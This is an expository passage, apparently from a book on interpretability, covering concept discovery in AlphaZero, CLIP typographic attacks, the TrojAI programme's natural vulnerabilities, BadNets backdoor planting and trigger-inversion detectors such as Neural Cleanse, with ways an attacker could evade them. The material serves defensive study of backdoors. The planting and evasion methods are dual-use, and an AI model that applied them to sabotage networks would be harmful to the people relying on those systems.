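The later layers were much harder to explain. McGrath and colleagues used a method that needs no labels to break those layers' activations into recurring patterns, but could not explain most of them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts from the early layers of another strong chess network with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. If AlphaZero has ideas that people lack, the later layers are a natural place to look, but probing for known concepts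 won't find them.

### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, developed a method for finding concepts in AlphaZero without human labels. They assumed that a concept is a direction in activation space, and that AlphaZero chooses one plan over another because the chosen plan contains more (or less) of some concept.

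AlphaZero's search supplies the comparisons. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the line of play that the search preferred and a line that it rated clearly worse. They recorded the network's activations after each move t, calling them z⁺ₜ for the better line and z⁻ₜ for the worse one. Then they looked for a direction v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

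The condition requires the better line to score at least as high as the worse one after every move. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is only better than nearby ones.

A v of all zeros also satisfies the condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum gap. Suppose that gap is 1 and the layer has three units. After the first move, the better line's activations exceed the worse line's by (2, 1, −1), and after the second move by (2, −1, 1). The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first unit, the one that was higher in the better line after both moves.

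The real layer has 16,384 units, and one position supplies at most a few dozen comparisons, even with the extra ones that Schut and colleagues took from later points in the preferred line. With so many more units than comparisons, some direction will fit almost any position. Many of the directions will therefore describe only a single position, and others will represent ideas that people already have.

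### Which directions are worth teaching?

As a first safeguard, Schut and colleagues used only positions from AlphaZero's games where the final network and a slightly weaker, earlier version preferred different moves. Whatever explained the final network's choice had probably developed late in training, when AlphaZero was already very strong.

Next, they tested whether each concept was teachable. They collected prototypes, other positions where the same direction separates the better line from the worse one. The student was an early copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. In the examples they show, the student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned as much about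 the concept from fifty passes through a small set of prototypes as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through the network. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and those from human games covered 7,857, although the raw boards were almost equally varied. They then tried to rebuild each candidate v from the main directions of each collection, and kept it if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions the researchers used.

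That comparison somewhat favours the candidates, since they came from AlphaZero's games. It also can't show that an idea is new to chess players, only that their recorded games represent it less well. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may closely resemble familiar ones, and that the new part may be where and how AlphaZero applies it.

### Four grandmasters

The final test was on four chess players who have all held world championship titles: Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play closely for the earlier paper.

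In phase 1, each player spent about two hours on puzzles from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The puzzles were not labeled by concept. In phase 2, the players had an hour to study AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles. In phase 3, they spent two hours on new puzzles from the same concepts. The split of puzzles between phases 1 and 3 was random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes showed faulty reasoning.

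| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last two gains as 16 and 6 points, but its own counts work out to 17 and 9.)

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

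Schut and colleagues do not describe a control group of players who studied something else between the two tests. They call the study a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

### One position

In one of the phase 1 puzzles, White must decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where it invites Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. This takes White one move longer than going to e3 directly, but the pawn push weakens the shelter around Black's king.

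The weakness matters several moves later. After some exchanges in the centre, White's queen stands on d4. Black moves a knight, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six, but White's pieces are active and Black's king is exposed, so White stands better. If Black's pawn were not on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

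Tempting an opponent to weaken a pawn is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues think the plan behind it here may be new. The plan is to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage rather than an immediate gain. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained in their own words why the pawn on h6 was a weakness.

Another puzzle from the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn right in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say the concept seems to involve using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and restrict the opponent's, but they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

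### Did the players learn the concept?

This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in phase 1 and two of the four in phase 3. Both correct answers were bishop moves, one that forced a rook into a passive position and one that discouraged a pawn advance. Neither involved a queen sacrifice, and a grandmaster might have found both without any lesson.

The scores may also have risen because players who had spent an hour with AlphaZero's solutions expected the answer to be a slow move that breaks the usual rules. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that top players look for unobvious moves all the time and so have less to gain from the hint. That is reasonable, though the player with the largest gain had started from zero out of 12. Some of that gain could also be luck, because a player who does unusually badly on one set of puzzles will tend to do better on the next.

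The researchers could easily have added a control by withholding the solutions for one of each player's concepts and still including that concept in phase 3. If scores had risen just as much on that concept, that would have meant the players learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. The student network had such a control, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for a network than for people.

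Even if the players improved only on the concepts they studied, it would be unclear what they had learned. Positions that share a direction in activation space may also share other features, such as a pawn structure, and strong players are very good at remembering patterns, so they might have memorized those features instead of learning the principle. One way to check would be to test them on positions that look unlike the studied ones but score high on the direction, and on positions that look similar but score low. A player who had grasped the principle should choose AlphaZero's moves in the first group and not be misled by the resemblance in the second.

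The direction also may not represent a principle that AlphaZero uses. When Schut and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction for a familiar strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is causal evidence, but only for themes where people had already listed the right moves. For the new concepts, the main evidence is that the direction separates good lines from bad ones and helps pick out useful training positions. The modular addition work went much further, because researchers could write down the network's method and calculate its answers from it.

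A chess coach may not mind, since players normally learn by practicing well-chosen positions. But the study measured players' agreement with AlphaZero on selected puzzles, not whether they won more games afterwards.

### A hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease

In medicine, researchers can test whether an idea extracted from a network is true of the world, as well as whether the network uses it. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. The model can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments circulating in the blood. A study published by the interpretability company Goodfire in January 2026 found that the model did this mainly by using the lengths of the fragments.

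That suggested that the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood differ between people with and without the disease, a hypothesis that no longer depends on the model. A plausible reason is that fragment patterns reflect how DNA was packed inside the cell and how the cell died, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News.

A simple classifier that Goodfire trained on fragment lengths alone reached a ROC-AUC of 0.78. Goodfire reports on its *Life Sciences* page that the classifier also worked on an independent group of people, and calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data).

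That claim seems premature. Success in a second group is good evidence of a correlation, but fragment lengths could differ for reasons other than the disease, such as age or how the samples were handled. Goodfire describes its test as a pilot study, and its account for customers presents experimental validation as a goal for Prima Mente rather than a result. Prima Mente has also been running studies that follow people over time.

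A feature found in another biological model did less well when outside researchers tested it. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature associated with prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a 2026 benchmark for detecting prophages, tested that feature on new genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA. It averaged 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2 averaged 0.680.

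## Weaknesses nobody planted

An attacker who discovers a natural Trojan, like the cow detector's reliance on grass, can use it much like a planted one. In two well-known cases, researchers looked inside an image classifier and saw how a picture might fool it.

### A map of an image classifier

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps the activations of InceptionV1, which won the 2014 classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the activations, a list of numbers, at one random spot in each. A standard algorithm arranged these lists in two dimensions, with similar lists close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell.

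A person can't interpret a list of several hundred averages, so the researchers turned each one into a picture with feature visualisation, which uses the gradient to adjust an image until it produces activations close to the chosen ones. The finished atlas has regions of fur, feet, water, fruit and lettering. The researchers also estimated which class each cell's activations favoured by multiplying those activations by the gradient of each class's score.

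In a middle layer, "fireboat" draws on patterns that look like windows, cranes and water. The window pattern supports "streetcar" even more strongly, and a background of water or buildings helps to separate the two. A reader of the atlas could guess that changing the background might change the answer. Carter and colleagues also used an atlas to explain another mistake, in which adding a picture of a baseball switches the classification from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Red stitching on white leather may excite some of the same units as a shark's gums and teeth.

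The atlas shows only patterns that occur in the sampled photographs. It would probably miss a planted trigger, because none of the million photographs would contain one.

### How CLIP matches images to text

InceptionV1 chooses from a fixed list of classes, but CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, can use any classes that a person writes down. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on captioned images from the internet. Training raises each image's score with its own caption and lowers its scores with other captions.

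Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the score as

score = xᵀWt / (‖x‖·‖t‖)

where x lists the activations of units near the end of the image network, t is the text network's output, and W is a fixed table of weights. To classify a photograph, a user scores it against the name of each class and takes the highest.

For a given text, Wt is a list of weights, one for each unit in x. A unit that responds to piggy banks will have a large positive weight for the text "piggy bank". Anything else that activates this unit will raise the score for "piggy bank", whether or not the picture contains one.

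### Units that respond to a thing and its name

Goh and colleagues studied each unit by collecting the photographs that activated it most and the English words that activated it most when printed as images. They also used feature visualisation, but when a unit responds to several kinds of picture, this method tends to jumble them together or show only one. They therefore trained a linear probe to recognise a theme, such as faces or lettering, and used it to steer the generated image toward that theme. This let them draw a face, a logo and a word for the same unit.

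One CLIP unit responded to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and the written word "spider". Another, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". In contrast, a person-detecting unit in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not much to drawings or text.

The researchers could interpret 76% of a random sample of 50 units. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could make no sense of the remaining 6%.

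The images that activate a unit most strongly can give a false idea of what else it responds to. For a few units, the group labelled hundreds of images from across the range of activations. A unit for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are far more common, mostly tracked the ethnicity of people in the picture. Someone who checked only the top images would have mistaken it for a harmless flag detector.

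### A label on an apple

If a unit responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on something else should raise the score for the thing. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed testing this after the group discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests and confirmed that attacks of this kind worked.

The best-known test used an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to it. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it was more confident with the label than without it. OpenAI called this a typographic attack.

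To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues printed a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the photographs with a linear probe on CLIP's units, which was right 74.2% of the time without the text. They counted an attack as a success only if the text changed the probe's answer to the target class.

| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Attack success rate |
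|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks reached 97%.

Three of these four texts came from looking at the units. The researchers found the fourth, "shark", by trying ImageNet's class names, which also turned up "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod". So once somebody has the idea of writing on the picture, they can find strong attacks without looking inside the network. The researchers got that idea from inspecting the units, along with some texts that aren't class names. Few people would have thought of trying "$$$", though it was the weakest of the four.

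In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) found that misleading text in images lowered CLIP's average accuracy across ten datasets from 61.6% to 34.6%.

It's debatable whether CLIP is wrong about the apple, because the photograph shows both an apple and the word "iPod", and CLIP had to choose a single class. Training also rewarded CLIP for reading, since people often repeat the words in a photograph when they caption it. But a doctor who wants to know whether a mole is malignant needs an answer that doesn't depend on text in the image. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of CLIP made for diagnosing skin lesions and found that adding text to the images cut its accuracy by up to 22%.

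### The parts that read

The attacks showed that writing in a picture changes CLIP's answer, but not which parts of the network pass on information about the writing. Hufe and colleagues looked for those parts in newer versions of CLIP, whose image networks are transformers. These networks cut the picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra summary token gathers information from the patches, and CLIP compares that token's final state with the text input.

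The researchers printed wrong class names on many photographs and trained two sets of linear probes on the summary token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word. The object became gradually easier to identify from layer to layer. The word was hard to identify in the early layers and became much easier in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the probes identified the word more than 99% of the time in every model.

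Attention heads carry information from the patches to the summary token, so Hufe and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on text. They printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the words. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, had unusually high shares.

They then ablated heads one at a time, starting with the highest share, by setting each head's contribution to the summary token to zero. They kept a head ablated only if this improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one percentage point. No model lost more than about a tenth of its heads.

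In one of the larger models, the ablation raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text from 46.7% to 68.8%, while accuracy on the same kind of photographs without text fell from 83.2% to 82.6%. It recovered about three fifths of the accuracy lost to the text. The other models gained 17 to 21 points, and the largest loss on any ordinary test was 1.7 points, at recognising types of aircraft. Setting activations to zero can damage a network for unrelated reasons, but the small losses suggest that it did not do so here.

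A second experiment left the heads switched on but changed what they attended to. The attacks became weaker when the researchers forced the heads to attend to the summary token instead of the patches, and stronger when they forced the heads to attend to the patches.

The head with the highest share in the smallest model also works as a text detector. Its total attention to the patches separates photographs with printed labels from those without, with a ROC-AUC of 0.887. Many of the supposedly text-free photographs with high scores contained watermarks or copyright notices. A linear classifier trained for the same job scored 1.0 but was the worse detector, because it had learned what the researchers' artificial labels looked like and missed much of the real writing.

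Knowing the mechanism has not produced a clearly better defence. Azuma and Matsui's method leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains an extra token that goes in front of each class name. Hufe and colleagues compared this method with ablation on three sets of photographs containing real misleading text. Ablation did better on two, with 71.0% against 62.2% and 76.4% against 71.8%, but much worse on the third, with 60.6% against 82.8%. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that suppresses text-related features of a sparse autoencoder. It performed about as well as the trained token, and combining the two worked better than either alone on one of three tests.

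Ablation's main advantage is that it needs no training. On the skin-lesion model, it raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%, and accuracy without an attack improved on three of four datasets. But it protects only the summary token. Many chatbots that accept images also read the patches directly, and the patches still contain the writing.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the defence, reasoning that an attacker can't use gradients to optimise printed words. An attacker could still try different words, sizes and positions and keep whatever works, as in the search through ImageNet's class names.

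### False alarms in clean models

Natural Trojans are also a problem for people looking for planted ones. Many detectors rely on trigger inversion, which can find either kind. A detector run on CLIP might well find a trigger that works like the word "trash", and would then wrongly report sabotage.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence programme TrojAI, examined how often networks have weaknesses that nobody planted. In each round of the programme, competing teams judged which networks contained planted Trojans. The evaluators looked for clean networks that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged, and called them candidates for natural vulnerabilities. They avoided the word "Trojan" because it implies intent.

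Over the first twelve rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean networks (about 7%) were candidates. The share ranged from 1% to 14% by round.

These are counts of false alarms. The evaluators did not establish that the candidates had real weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't measure how common natural Trojans are. Some flagged networks may have had nothing wrong with them, and some that passed may have had weaknesses the detectors missed.

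To find out what the candidates had in common, the evaluators compared them with 10,000 random, same-sized groups of clean networks. In round 4, the only setting that stood out was adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered slightly to fool the network. It tended to be stronger for the candidates. In round 5, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in use. Networks may learn bad shortcuts from those reviews, or the detectors may work poorly on networks trained on them. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and neither pattern appeared in every round.

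### Searching for accidental triggers

The evaluators also looked for weaknesses directly in the traffic-sign networks of round 11. Some of these networks had planted triggers, which were small coloured polygons on the sign. The evaluators used gradients to design patches that would make a network, whether clean or Trojaned, misread signs in a consistent way. They tried patches of three sizes, on the sign and in the background, and repeated each attack five times from different starting points.

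Large patches in the background worked on almost every network, probably because a patch that size acts as the main sign in the picture. Small background patches usually succeeded less than 20% of the time. Patches covering 5–15% of the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, did somewhat better. Black squares, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs did worse than the designed patches, so covering part of the sign does not explain the effect.

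Clean and Trojaned networks were about equally easy to fool, except that small patches on signs reached success rates above 80% only on Trojaned networks. The evaluators found that many of these patches had recreated the planted trigger. When a Trojan affected the kind of sign under attack, 73% of the patches caused the same wrong answer as the planted trigger, and most of those looked similar to the original polygon.

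Once the evaluators removed patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and Trojaned networks disappeared. None of the remaining small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. (The final report's sentence about the 80% limit, as printed, refers to patches that do share a label with a planted trigger. That contradicts its own results, so a "not" has probably gone missing.)

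Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. The evidence for the second claim is thin. The evaluators wanted to know whether networks with stronger natural weaknesses set off more false alarms, but round 11 had only one candidate among its 108 clean networks, which left too few false alarms to look for a correlation. They did not run the patch test on the rounds with many candidates, such as round 5.

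### Weaknesses without a patch

A natural Trojan can also be an ordinary part of the scene. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies satellite images and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An army could build a soccer field on its base so that the network labels the base a school.

To look for such associations, the evaluators trained a network on more than a million satellite images of about 60 kinds of site. They then took one kind at a time and compared the network's error rate under two conditions, such as morning and the rest of the day. If the network gets a share p of n images wrong under one condition and p′ of n′ under the other, the score is

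S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p\* is the error rate for both groups together. For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 gave a score of 14.3 in size. Images from a band of longitudes between 30° and 60° east gave 15.5.

Scores that high rule out chance, even though the evaluators picked the most extreme result from several hundred ways of dividing up the day. But they don't show that the effect is large, since with 10,000 images in each group, error rates of 50% and 40% would already give a score of 14.2. The images may also differ in other ways, because bases at one longitude may look different from bases elsewhere. The method finds conditions under which the network does badly, but someone still has to work out whether an attacker could create them. An army can build a soccer field to confuse a network, for example, but it can't move its base to another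 longitude.

### Accident or sabotage?

In round 11, a small patch that worked almost every time was probably a planted trigger, and one that worked half the time was probably a natural weakness. This rule depended on the evaluators having made their triggers as reliable as possible. If an attacker settled for a trigger that worked 60% of the time, it would look like a natural weakness.

Nobody planted a response to the word "trash" in OpenAI's CLIP, yet adding that word to images had a 95.4% success rate while changing less than 8% of the pixels. A detector that treated every success rate above 80% as a sign of sabotage would have wrongly flagged CLIP.

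The source of a weakness is better evidence of whether someone planted it than its strength is. Captions that repeat the words in a picture are an obvious innocent source of CLIP's weakness, which appears in every size of the model that Hufe and colleagues tested. An investigator could check a suspect network by training a new one on data known to be clean and seeing whether the same weakness appears. If it does, the weakness can arise without sabotage. Its absence would make sabotage more likely, though two networks trained without sabotage can also learn different shortcuts. Buyers often can't run this test because the supplier has kept the training data.

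## Reconstructing a planted trigger in an image classifier

A buyer without the training data can still use trigger inversion with just the network and some correctly labelled test pictures, which buyers usually have. Researchers developed the method after a 2017 demonstration that a dishonest supplier could easily plant a Trojan in a traffic-sign classifier.

### A yellow square on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays another company to train a network. The customer chooses the network's design, holds back some test pictures, and accepts the trained network if it does well enough on them. Because the design is fixed, a dishonest trainer can't add a separate trigger detector, so the ordinary weights have to recognise both the trigger and the signs.

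The researchers acted as the dishonest trainer. Their network found signs in photographs taken from a car and sorted them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some training photographs, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the stop signs in the copies, and labelled those signs as speed limits. They trained two more networks, one with a small picture of a bomb as the trigger and the other with a flower.

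| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They checked that no cars were around and took the note down afterwards.)

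The networks with the yellow square and flower triggers would probably have passed the customer's accuracy test. The bomb Trojan was less well hidden, since its network's accuracy on speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the network without a Trojan. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have questioned the lower figure.

Gu and colleagues then found that three groups of neurons in one of the later layers were active only when the trigger was in the picture. These neurons still affected the network's accuracy after the researchers retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network got 74.9% of clean signs right but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, while a network retrained from one without the Trojan scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Multiplying the weights that fed the three groups by 20 before the retraining cut accuracy on signs with the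 trigger to 45.1%, though accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

They found these neurons by comparing pictures with and without the trigger. An inspector doesn't have the trigger and so has to search for it.

### The smallest patch for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, searched for triggers by measuring how much of a picture has to change to alter its classification. In a clean network, a patch that makes every picture register as a speed limit sign has to override a stop sign in one picture and a warning sign in the next, so it needs to be large. In a network with a Trojan, the attacker's small patch already works on every picture, so the smallest patch that works for the attacker's chosen class can be no larger than the trigger.

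The search adjusts two grids of numbers, a pattern d and a mask m. The pattern gives a colour for every pixel. The mask gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the pattern covers the original picture x there:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. At 0.25, the new pixel is 75% original and 25% pattern. An attacker's sticker has a mask of only zeros and ones, but allowing values in between lets gradient descent shrink the mask gradually.

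For a given class c, the search looks for the m and d that minimise

loss(f(x′), c) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean pictures, where f is the network and |m| is the sum of all the numbers in the mask. The first term is small when the network puts the altered pictures in class c, and the second is small when the patch covers little of the picture. The procedure keeps adjusting λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, so that the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures.

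An inspector doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so they have to run the search once for every class. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, each search took about 15 seconds and all of them took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the 100 most suspicious and a random 100 for comparison.

### Picking out the odd class

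The scan produces one mask size per class, and the next step is to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose a network has ten classes with these made-up mask sizes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 98 | 102 | 95 | 110 | 105 | 99 | 101 | 97 | 104 | 22 |
| Distance from median | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 78 |
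| Index | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 15.0 |

The median size is 100, halfway between the two middle values, 99 and 101. The median of the distances in the second row is 3.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 5.19, an estimate of the standard deviation. (In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle, and 1.4826 is 1 divided by 0.6745.) Dividing each distance by 5.19 gives the index in the last row. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

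Class 9 has an index of 15.0, far above the threshold. Class 3 comes close at 1.9, but it would not count even above the threshold, because its mask is larger than usual.

The method uses medians because the abnormal value barely affects them. The mask of size 22 would pull an ordinary mean down to 93.3 and push the standard deviation up to about 25, so its own score would be only 2.8.

### What the scan recovered

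Wang and colleagues tested six Trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. They had Trojaned four of the networks themselves by Gu's method, using a small white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition networks from another research group, which had designed its triggers to excite particular neurons strongly. The attacker's class had an index above 3 in all six Trojaned networks, and no class in the clean networks reached 2.

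The scan also flagged classes with no planted trigger, one in one of the borrowed networks and 23 in the network that recognizes 1,283 people. An index of 2 is a loose cutoff for so many classes. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or 29 of 1,283, would fall that far below the median by chance. But the clean version of that network had no flagged classes, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues think the flagged classes were easier to attack than the rest, which would make them mild natural Trojans.

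The recovered patches were all smaller than the attackers' triggers:

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (65 people) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Borrowed network, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Borrowed network, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered patch was in the same corner as the planted one and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. The penalty on |m| removes any pixel that the network doesn't need. In the two borrowed networks, the recovered patch differed from the planted one in position and appearance but caused the same misclassification.

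A repair based on a recovered patch can leave the original trigger working, even if the two have the same effect before the repair. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the borrowed network with the square trigger by switching off 30% of the neurons in its second-to-last layer, starting with those that the recovered patch activated most. The recovered patch's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's square still worked 87.3% of the time. Testing the repair with only the recovered patch would have made the network seem nearly safe.

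Retraining worked better. The researchers took a tenth of the training pictures, put the recovered patch on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the network for one more epoch. This cut the original trigger's success rate on the borrowed network from 99.9% to 3.7%. On the traffic-sign network it fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, while accuracy on clean signs dropped from 96.5% to 92.9%. The same training without the patch left the traffic-sign trigger working 95.7% of the time, so most of the improvement came from knowing roughly what the trigger was.

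### Ways round the outlier test

An attacker can defeat the test by using a larger trigger, because the recovered mask grows with it. On the traffic-sign network, with its 32 × 32 pixel pictures, the attacker's class stopped standing out once the planted square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. The limit was higher for the network with 1,283 people, at 39% of the picture, probably because changing so many different faces into one person normally takes a very large patch.

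The test also assumes that most classes are clean. If five of the ten masks in the made-up example had size 22, the median would drop to about 60, the typical distance from it would be nearly 40, and no class would have an index above 1. Real mask sizes vary more than the made-up ones, and the traffic-sign scan failed at a much lower proportion, once more than 8 of the 43 classes had triggers. Even then, every class with a trigger had a smaller mask than every class without one, and the recovered patches looked like the originals, so a person inspecting them could have found the triggers that the outlier test missed.

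A third possibility is a trigger that works only on pictures of one class. Gu and colleagues' yellow square may have been such a trigger, because they used it only on stop signs in training. The basic search could miss it, because that search looks for a patch that changes the network's answer on pictures of every class. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of classes separately, which for 43 classes means 1,806 searches instead of 43. This worked when they tried it on a digit-recognition network with a Trojan for one pair.

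### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse puts the same pattern on every picture, but some triggers have no fixed pattern. For example, a trigger might reduce the brightness of every pixel by 20%. The formula can represent this with a black pattern and a mask of 0.2 everywhere. In a picture 32 pixels square, though, the size of that mask is 205, which is about 13 times the size of the white square in the traffic-sign experiment and far too large to stand out as unusually small.

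No fixed m and d can reproduce a trigger that shifts the whole picture one pixel to the left, because each pixel takes the value of its neighbour, which is different in every photograph. Attackers have used triggers of this kind, including colour filters, slight warping, and patterns that a second network generates separately for each picture.

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), led by a different Wang, looked for something that such triggers do have in common. The network assigns a picture with the trigger to the attacker's class whatever else the picture shows, so some of the network's internal activations should take nearly the same values whenever the trigger is present. The researchers tested this in networks with six kinds of Trojan and found that it held for most triggered pictures.

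Their method, FeatureRE, therefore moves the search from the pixels to the activations. It cuts the network in two at the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan the picture for patterns. The first part, A, turns a picture into activations a, and the second part, B, turns the activations into an answer. The search then minimises

loss(B((1 − m)·a + m·p), c)

This is nearly the formula from before, but m now selects activations instead of pixels, and p gives the fixed values that replace them.

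Pixels have an obvious range of allowed values, from black to full brightness. Activations don't, so an unrestricted search could settle on values that no picture would ever produce. FeatureRE prevents this by training a second network, F, at the same time. F alters pictures, and p has to be the average of the activations that the altered pictures produce. The search also sets three limits:

- The altered pictures must stay close to the originals.
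- The chosen activations must vary little from one altered picture to the next.
- The mask may cover only about 5% of the activations.

If inserting p into the activations of ordinary pictures sends more than 80% of them to class c, FeatureRE reports a Trojan.

Wang and Mei's group compared it with four older methods that search for a fixed pattern in the picture. They did not test Neural Cleanse itself, but one of the four, TABOR, is a refinement of it. For each kind of trigger, the methods had ten clean pictures per class and had to tell 20 Trojaned networks from 20 clean ones, so guessing would get half of them right.

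| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 95% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 83% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 93% |
| Warping | 78% | 73% | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| New pattern for each picture | 58% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 95% |

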